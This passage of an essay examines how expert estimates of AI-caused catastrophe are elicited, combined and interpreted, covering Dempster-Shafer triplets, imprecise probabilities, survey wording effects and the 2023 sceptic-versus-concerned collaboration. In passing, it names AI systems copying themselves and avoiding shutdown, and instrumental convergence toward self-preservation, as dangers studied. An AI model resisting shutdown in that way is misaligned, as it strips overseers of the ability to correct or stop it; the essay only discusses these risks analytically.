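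Even the outcome in 2100 would not show which summary is most accurate, because nobody will be there to calculate the scores unless humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast scores best. The panel's mean of 14.0% would have a Brier score of 0.0195, compared with 0.0004 for its median of 2% and 0.00008 for its geometric mean of odds of 0.9%. A forecast of 0% would score perfectly.

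## The case against single probabilities: belief, plausibility and intervals

Every summary so far, including the density, starts from one probability per expert. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to this. A single probability mixes chance, such as which face of a die will come up, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance.

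### A die with three unseen sides

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks for the probability of rolling a star, a reasonable answer is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But you know for certain only that the probability is between 1/6, if all three unseen sides are blank, and 4/6, if they all have stars.

Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, which here is 2/6. The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance. Once you have seen every side, both numbers equal the ordinary probability.

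The terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer expanded in 1976. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, explain that it assigns weight, or mass, to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. If m(B) is the mass on the set B, and all the masses add up to one, then

Belief in A = Σ m(B), over every set B that lies entirely inside A

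Plausibility of A = Σ m(B), over every set B that overlaps A

A yes-or-no question needs only three masses, which Lohn writes as the triplet [C, N, I]. C is the mass for catastrophe, N for no catastrophe, and I for ignorance, meaning "one or the other". Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

### Two experts who both say 25%

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

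p = C / (C + N)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a 25% probability of catastrophe. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

A density of point estimates cannot show this difference. An expert who is certain that the risk is 5% might have the triplet [0.05, 0.95, 0], while one who says 5% but has no idea might have [0.001, 0.019, 0.98]. The analyst gives both estimates the same kernel. Asking experts for a range around their estimate would reveal how uncertain each one is and distinguish the two. Lohn considers full distributions better than single numbers, but objects that they impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies.

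Triplets might also show what a disagreement is about. For the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, Lohn uses estimates of 25% and 0.1%, close to the 20% and 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The concerned side could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both would have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the two groups the questions that would settle whether they were this close, but Lohn doubts it, because the concerned side gave weight to cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

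Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. He admits that the answers may be less accurate than probabilities, which forecasters have had more practice giving. Plausibility is also easy to misread. Almost any outcome that nobody knows much about has a Plausibility near 100%, and a headline that extinction is "99.7% plausible" would sound like a forecast.

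The formula for p is a bigger problem. It gives a probability of 100% for another of Lohn's examples, an expert with the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8], who has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. *The intersection probability* (2022) describes several other conversions. One, the pignistic transformation, divides the ignorance equally among the outcomes it covers (*A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment*, 2008). With two outcomes, the result is C + I/2, which for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is 49.9%. Dividing the Plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of both Plausibilities gives almost the same answer. So the two triplets stand for the same probability only under Lohn's formula.

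### Combining the triplets

Dempster's rule combines evidence from different sources, which in Lohn's example are two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If their reliability is independent, there is a 60% chance that both are reliable, a 20% chance that only Mrs Peacock is, a 15% chance that only Miss Scarlett is, and a 5% chance that neither is. If there was only one killer, they can't both be reliable, so Dempster's rule removes the 60% and rescales the remaining 40% to 100%. The result is 50% Belief in Mustard's guilt, 37.5% Belief in Plum's, and 12.5% ignorance.

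For two experts' triplets, the deleted part is the conflict K:

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K)

The formula for N has the same form, and the remaining ignorance is I₁I₂ / (1 − K). Yager's rule uses the same products but adds the conflict, K, to the ignorance instead of dividing by 1 − K.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' values for each mass and rescales the results so they sum to one. If no expert assigns any mass to ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. Lohn prefers it to averaging partly because he thinks the order in which the analyst combines experts affects the result less. But in the case he describes, simple averaging gives the same answer in either order.

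The table applies these rules to Lohn's main example, two experts who say 15% and 20%, and to the 25% and 0.1% from the adversarial collaboration. Each cell gives Belief and then Plausibility, or one figure where they are equal. In the rows for 30% reliability, the analyst multiplies each expert's C and N by 0.3 and treats the rest as ignorance.

| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Rule | 15% and 20% | 25% and 0.1% |
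|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32%, 100% | 25%, 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 0.033% |
| All evidence against | Yager | 3%, 32% | 0.025%, 25% |
| All evidence against | Logarithmic | 17% | 1.8% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8%, 58% | 5.4%, 56% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6%, 59% | 5.3%, 57% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Logarithmic | 5.2%, 75% | 0.5%, 73% |

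How the analyst interprets the experts' answers often matters more than which rule combines them. Under Dempster's rule, answers of 15% and 20% give a Belief of 32% if the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, but 4.2% if the analyst treats them as evidence against catastrophe. The 30% is also a guess, and it changes 0.033% to a range from 5.4% to 56%.

The 0.033% comes from the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.999, 0]. The product of the two masses on catastrophe is 0.00025, and the conflict is 0.2505. Dividing 0.00025 by 1 − 0.2505 = 0.7495 gives about 0.00033, a third of the lower estimate. When neither expert assigns any mass to ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds, here 1/3 × 1/999. This treats 50% as the starting point, so the 25% estimate counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from 1% and then found independent evidence,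 the combined probability would be 3.2%.

Adding experts makes the result more extreme. For the panel of ten, whose mean estimate is 14%, Dempster's rule gives a probability of catastrophe of about 1 in 280 quintillion if none of them admits any ignorance. Yager's rule gives a Belief close to zero and a Plausibility of 94%, an interval so wide that it rules out very little.

### Zadeh's objection

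The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule with an example that Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The rule discards every combination of diagnoses in which the doctors disagree, which leaves only the tumour. Belief in a tumour becomes 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

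*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) goes further and allows evidence to be combined only if both sources could be describing the same population without contradiction. Imagine 1,000 possible futures. An expert who says 25% labels 250 of them as catastrophes, and one who says 0.1% labels one. However they place the labels, they disagree about at least 249 futures, so this test rules out combining their estimates with Dempster's rule. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) replies with a different model of the evidence, in which the restriction does not apply.

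Others blame the setup of Zadeh's example. *Zadeh Example*, which builds on a 2005 defence by Rolf Haenni, points out that neither doctor considered the other's main diagnosis. If the analyst assumes that at least one doctor is right, rather than that both are, 98% of the mass goes to "meningitis or concussion" and the plausibility of a tumour falls to 2%. This is a sensible fix for the doctors' case, but for the experts at 25% and 0.1% it gives the same wide range as Yager's rule, 0.025% to 25%.

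Dempster's rule can disregard one expert even when conflict is low, so avoiding it only when experts strongly disagree is not enough. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) describes two equally reliable doctors for whom the rule returns exactly the first doctor's diagnosis, whether the conflict between them is high or low. Lohn accepts that these varied and sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

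### Should governments use the numbers at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say governments should not use the estimates in their decisions at all. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that nobody can justify these particular numbers. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

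Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a risk estimate to a sceptic. The first is to use past events, as car insurers do with accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts with a physical model, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and their written reasons contained little that Narayanan and Kapoor would call special knowledge.

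Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record does not help much, because it cannot show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same except that they never go below 1%. If the two forecast different events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better one with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

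Those figures depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. A test that used only events with a true probability below 1% would need about a thousand. And if someone gives a 1% probability to each event on a long list of independent one-in-a-million events, 300 in a row that don't occur would be strong evidence that the probabilities are exaggerated. The real obstacle, as they point out earlier, is that no such list exists for events like extinction by AI.

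They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The log score also gives forecasters a reason to give higher estimates, because its penalty for a forecast of 0% is unlimited if the event happens.

They think even a sound number can mislead, because most people have no intuition for very small or very large ones. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was *only* 15%. But this example also supports the opposite conclusion, because without the number nobody would have known that she saw a roughly one-in-seven chance of doom and still considered herself an optimist.

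Critics replied that uncertainty about the risk means it could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about what affects the risk. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but a policy chosen only on that basis could be far too weak if the risk is high. They partly answer this criticism by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is.

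### Sets of probabilities

A less drastic option is to keep probability but give up the single number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes denied in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value. Modern versions of this idea represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities. For someone who cannot choose between the sceptics and the concerned side, the set might include every value from 0.1% to 25%.

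The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard rule for learning, which is to update each member of the set separately. If new evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, 0.1% becomes 1.0% and 25% becomes 77%. The interval moves up, but the odds at the top are still 333 times those at the bottom, and evidence that everyone interprets the same way never reduces that ratio.

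Complete ignorance makes this worse. A person whose set contains every probability between 0 and 1 will still have all of them after any evidence short of proof. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines it as a problem for people who want the set to include everything compatible with their evidence. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that a large class of sets avoids it. One example is the set of all beta distributions whose two parameters add up to 2. Their means cover everything between 0 and 100%, but after 98 trials without a failure, the means are all below 2%. This remedy is harder to apply to extinction because there are no repeated trials.

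### Choosing with an interval

The safeguard in the earlier example costs 60 units and prevents a loss of 1,000. If the risk is anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, the expected loss without the safeguard is between 1 and 250 units. Buying it is better if the risk is above 6%, and the interval includes values above and below that threshold. The next table shows how some common decision rules handle this.

| Rule | Most it would pay for the safeguard | Single probability with the same result |
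|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst value in the interval | 250 | 25% |
| Minimise the largest possible regret | 125.5 | 12.55% |
| Give the worst value a weight of ¼ and the best ¾ | 63.25 | 6.3% |
| Allow any option that is best for some value | No answer between 1 and 250 | None |

Regret here means how much worse an option is than the best one for a given probability. At a price of 60, buying could cost up to 59 units more than the best option and refusing up to 190 more, so buying is the better choice under the regret rule.

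The worst-case rule depends entirely on whose estimates are in the set. Adding the panel member who said 90% would raise the maximum payment under this rule from 250 to 900. The permissive rule in the last row avoids that problem, but only because it doesn't settle the choice the government faces.

The philosopher Adam Elga showed that such rules can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose a person is offered two bets on the same event, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the person's probability for the event runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value could be as low as −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. The worst-case rule, applied to each bet separately, therefore rejects both, and the permissive rule allows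 the person to reject both.

No single probability would lead someone to reject both bets, because rejecting A requires a probability of at least 60% and rejecting B requires one of at most 40%. The person could avoid the loss by considering both bets as one plan. Elga objects that someone who cares only about expected money should not need to consider the first bet when evaluating the second. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that Elga has not established his case against imprecise probabilities.

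### The reply from defenders of probability

Defenders of single probabilities point out that the government must either buy the safeguard or not. Whatever rule it uses, the highest price it will pay implies a weighting of the possible risks. The worst-case rule puts all the weight on 25%, and the regret rule gives the two ends equal weight. Someone who states the weights openly can defend or correct them, and can then use the law of total probability to combine them into a single number. In Elga's example, the worst-case rule in effect uses 80% for bet A and 10% for bet B, and this switch costs the person $5.

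This argument shows that reporting an interval leaves the weighting to whoever makes the decision. It does not show that the person already knew the right number. A government could choose 12.55% to keep its decisions consistent and still have no evidence for 12.55% over 5%.

Belief and Plausibility do not remove the need for weights either. In Philippe Smets's belief-function model, people use one set of numbers to describe their evidence and another to place bets. Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must use the pignistic transformation to convert the first set into the second. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this transformation implies paying up to 499 units for the safeguard, whereas Lohn's formula would justify only 250.

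## How far the spread reflects knowledge

Intervals, triplets and densities are all based on survey answers. A wide spread in those answers can come from real disagreement about AI, but also from how the question was asked and who chose to respond.

### One sample, two formats

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were close to those of the superforecasters and experts.

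In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. For instance, a person has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. The participants then filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance". Their median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

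The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000 and the estimate for AI alone by a factor of 600,000. (Some accounts give a larger drop because they compare the 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI alone.) The AI estimate fell by 5.8 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the range of about 5.6 covered by the middle 90% of the tournament's non-zero answers to the same question.

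The organisers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows which change mattered more. Researchers could find out with a survey that randomly assigns respondents to four groups, one for each combination of answer format (percentages or odds) and examples (with or without).

Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead author, describes a partial test in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When his team removed the lowest examples from the list, several participants chose the lowest remaining number. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and used the bottom of whatever scale they saw. In the second case, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is really an estimate.

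Examples can also improve an answer. Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves very little, but researchers can test different question formats on hundreds of known risks to see which gives the most accurate answers. Karger's colleagues had begun such an experiment, and early results suggested that the format affects accuracy. However, the best format for known risks may not be the best for an event with no past cases.

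As of that interview, nobody had repeated the public experiment with experts or superforecasters. Both groups would probably be less sensitive to the format, since most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to thinking about small probabilities. But if the AI experts' median moved only a fifth as far on the logarithmic scale as the public's did, it would still fall by a factor of 14, from 3% to about 0.2%, which is below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Readers could not detect this kind of error from a density, because the whole curve would move and its shape could stay the same.

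### Wording, round numbers and forced totals

Changing the wording within the percentage format has had much smaller effects. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances and 19.4% for the narrower question about humans' inability to control AI. The gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference in wording explains less than half a percent of the variance in the answers, so nearly all the disagreement was among people who had read the same question.

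The medians for those two questions, 5% and 10%, make the effect look larger than it is. People favour round numbers, so a median tends to stay at one popular answer and then jump to the next. If 42 of 100 respondents answer below 5%, 15 answer exactly 5% and 43 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. It stays at 5% if six people move from the lowest group to the highest, but rises to 10% if eight do. For the same reason, the unchanged median of 5% in 2022 and 2023 is weak evidence that opinion did not change.

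The cluster at 50% probably includes some people who have no idea. If they are one respondent in twenty, their answers contribute 2.5 percentage points to the mean. Researchers could ask a follow-up question to check whether respondents who answered 50% meant an even chance.

Asking experts to divide 100% among several outcomes introduces its own distortions. Someone who thinks an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance has to enter 0.0001% and fit the other answers around it, so it is tempting to round to 0% or 1%. The number of options also affects the answers, because someone with no opinion may spread the points evenly, which puts 20% on each of five options. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which used five levels of harm, the highest averages for catastrophic harm were 21.5% and 21.0%, close to the 20% that an even split would give. The averages for other risks were lower,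 so the experts were not all dividing their points evenly. Still, nobody can tell from the two averages alone how far they reflect the experts' judgement rather than the layout of the form.

### The disputed LEAP question

One criticism of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about the pace of AI progress concerned the options. Panellists had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and could not answer "none of these". In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, which a critic called extremely fast for a slowest option. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the complaint about the missing option, but it also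 shows that panellists who chose the same scenario could mean quite different things.

The other criticism led the Forecasting Research Institute to describe its 23% for rapid progress as an expected share of the panel's votes in 2030 instead of a probability. The two can be far apart. Take an expert who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her expected vote share is

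0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

That is more than twice her probability of rapid progress. Nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from the 23% without also knowing how well the experts expect the panel to judge.

### Who is missing from the curve

In 2022, only about 17% of the researchers invited by AI Impacts answered its survey. The mean answer to the undated extinction question was 15.7%. The survey results can't rule out that the people who did not answer would have averaged half as much, which would make the mean for everyone invited about 9%, or twice as much, which would make it about 29%.

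Selection can also exclude the highest and lowest estimates. The 2022 tournament took months, and Karger estimated that it would take an expert some 50 hours. He told 80,000 Hours that the most worried experts may have preferred to spend that time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. If both patterns were common, the tournament lost many of the most worried experts and least worried superforecasters, and the real gap between the two groups is wider than the published one. Karger doubts that the absence of the most worried experts matters much, since the participating experts' estimates resembled those from earlier expert surveys.

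Smaller surveys can have far stronger selection effects. Critics of the February 2026 survey at the Summit on Existential Security pointed out that AI ethicists are unlikely to attend a meeting with that name. No respondent answered less than 5%, whereas at least half of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered 5% or less. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote, and the median after the talk was 70%. Both surveys may accurately describe the people in the room, but a density plot of either would show almost no estimates in the range where most superforecasters' estimates fall.

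Some people are missing from every survey because they refuse to give a number. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has said only that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by an asteroid. People who find AI catastrophe far-fetched seem more likely to refuse, which would leave too few low estimates in the distribution. An analyst can at least report the number of people who skipped the question next to the number who answered 0%.

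### Have any of the forecasters earned more weight?

If the more accurate forecasters tended to give higher or lower estimates of the risk, an analyst could weight that part of the curve more heavily. The tournament's organisers checked this in 2025 using the 38 resolved questions. The next table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* for the four results on AI progress. Three are benchmark scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and the fourth is AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

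| Result | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results are not independent, since one general surprise about language models could explain them all. Treated as a single surprise, with average probabilities of 24.6% from the experts and 9.7% from the superforecasters, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

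The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Overall, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

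Within the tournament, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. But this doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally knowledgeable. Karger's team had earlier compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found that their short-term forecasts hardly differed, so their accuracy could not differ much either. The test could also easily have missed a moderate correlation, because with only 29 AI experts, a correlation has to be about 0.37 or more to be significant at the usual 5% level.

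In the public sample, people with more accurate short-term forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. One possible reason is that people who answer carelessly will score badly and may also overstate small probabilities. The public was far less accurate than the tournament's participants, so this pattern is a poor guide to which experts to trust.

Two other results are relevant to how much of the spread is noise. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which means that many individual errors pointed in different directions and cancelled out. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the formulas did well because many of the questions were about slow-moving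 quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change formula would also give human extinction a probability of zero every year, and would score perfectly until extinction happened.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but even those on which the groups disagree may do little to show which group is more accurate. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

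*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is due soon. That fits the data, but so does a simpler explanation. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems much more capable than today's should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

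Overestimating other people's worry is an error, and there is some evidence that such errors matter. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and his colleagues paid one group for accurate forecasts and another for predicting what superforecasters would say. Both groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate than a third group with no incentive. The organisers can therefore score forecasts for 2100 without waiting until then. But this method rewards agreement with the reference group, so an expert who has noticed a danger that superforecasters have missed would lose points for saying so.

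### Eight weeks of argument

If the spread came mainly from people knowing different facts, discussion should narrow it. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger is unsure whether persuasion caused even this much narrowing, since news about AI was changing at the same time.

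He also described an unproductive type of exchange in which an expert would base a forecast on the estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Such an expert adds another forecast to the distribution but no new information, much like the papers that repeat someone else's estimate of the social cost of carbon.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more focused attempt, an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the two sides read, wrote and argued, partly on video calls. The table gives the median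 for each side.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

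Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not the main explanation. (A reader did notice one gap. The concerned group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' version of it left this out.)

The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the researchers expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the small effect is partly a matter of logic, because if one short-term question could resolve most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

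The table shows that they hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, where "powerful" means better than humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how fast. The tournament's forecasts followed a similar pattern. Its experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and its superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

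The two sides' estimates for 2100 are 2.3 apart in base-10 log-odds, but their estimates for severe harm within 1,000 years are only 0.2 apart. The same 22 people answered both questions, yet a density of the 2100 estimates could have two clear peaks, while a density of the 1,000-year estimates would almost certainly have one. This is partly because "severe harm" includes a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. But much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous seems to be about timing.

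The rest of the spread may come from general outlook. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned side gave them more weight. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and pandemics. Karger pointed out that this could reflect a reasonable belief that civilisation is fragile, which would affect every estimate, or plain optimism and pessimism. The estimates alone are not enough to tell which.

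### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

A different explanation is that sceptics have not studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, and described two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other sees future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale, but did not ask for probabilities.

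Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like self-preservation. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

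The evidence is weak for Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample included about ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary through their work. And when Field gave the respondents a short text that included some well-known warnings about AI, their views did not change significantly.

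The 2023 collaboration is stronger evidence against the idea that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, understood the other side's case, and ended with an estimate of 0.12%. They were mostly superforecasters, not AI researchers, so Field could still be right about some of the researchers. But unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation if people who know the arguments well are just as sceptical.

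### When two peaks are two views

Field's two camps may also be less separate than they sound. The survey shows that certain beliefs go together. For example, experts who think AI is just a tool also tend to think that people can switch it off. This pattern would appear whether the experts formed two distinct groups or were spread evenly between the two views. Responses to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale. It would have been 2 if half the experts had chosen each end of the scale, and 1.41 if they had spread evenly over all five options. The actual figure fits a single broad hump in the middle at least as well as two camps.

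Conversely, two groups with different views can produce a single peak. If two equally large groups each have a Normal distribution with the same standard deviation, their combined density has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In base-10 log-odds, the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts are 0.91 apart, so the standard deviation within each group would have to be below 0.46, a factor of about 3 in the odds, to produce two peaks. Both groups were far more divided than that, so the combined curve would be one wide hump. Plotting the two groups as separate layers would show the difference that counting peaks would miss.

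An analyst who finds two peaks should therefore check what produced them before describing them as two schools of thought. Peaks at 10% and 50% may appear because people favour round numbers. The two clusters at the Summit may partly reflect two meanings of "disempowerment", in which case respondents were answering different questions and their estimates do not belong on the same curve. The peaks from the 2023 collaboration would reflect real disagreement, since the two sides had discussed the question for weeks and gave different reasons for their answers. But the peaks would be equally high only because the organisers chose 11 people from each side.

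Where the two views are genuine, it is more informative to report each one separately, with the number of people who hold it, their median estimate and their main reasons. For the collaboration, that means reporting 0.12% for people who expect the world to keep changing slowly and 20% for people who expect AI to overtake humans within decades.

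## When the shape of the distribution changes a decision

Suppose a reader thinks the two sides of the 2023 collaboration, one at 0.12% and the other at 20%, are equally likely to be right. For a single choice with fixed payoffs, this reader should act as if the risk were known to be about 10%, because only the mean matters. Other decisions also depend on how the weight is spread around the mean.

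### Research before the decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and full protection costs 20. If the risk is known to be 10%, the expected loss without protection is 10, so protection is not worth buying and research into the risk has no value.

Now suppose the risk is 91% with probability 0.1 and 1% with probability 0.9. The mean is still 10%, and someone who has to choose immediately should still go without protection. But someone who can first learn which risk is the true one will buy protection only if it is 91%. The expected cost is then

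0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9

Research that settles the question is therefore worth up to 7.1 units (10 minus 2.9). Economists call this the value of information.

Research can be worthless even when the spread is wide. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the mean is again 10%, but learning the true risk would not change the decision, because protection is worthwhile only above 20%. The research also has to be accurate enough. In the example with 91% and 1%, a study that identifies the true risk 80% of the time is worth about 2.3 units, but one that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because even a result pointing to 91% raises the mean risk only to 19.5%.

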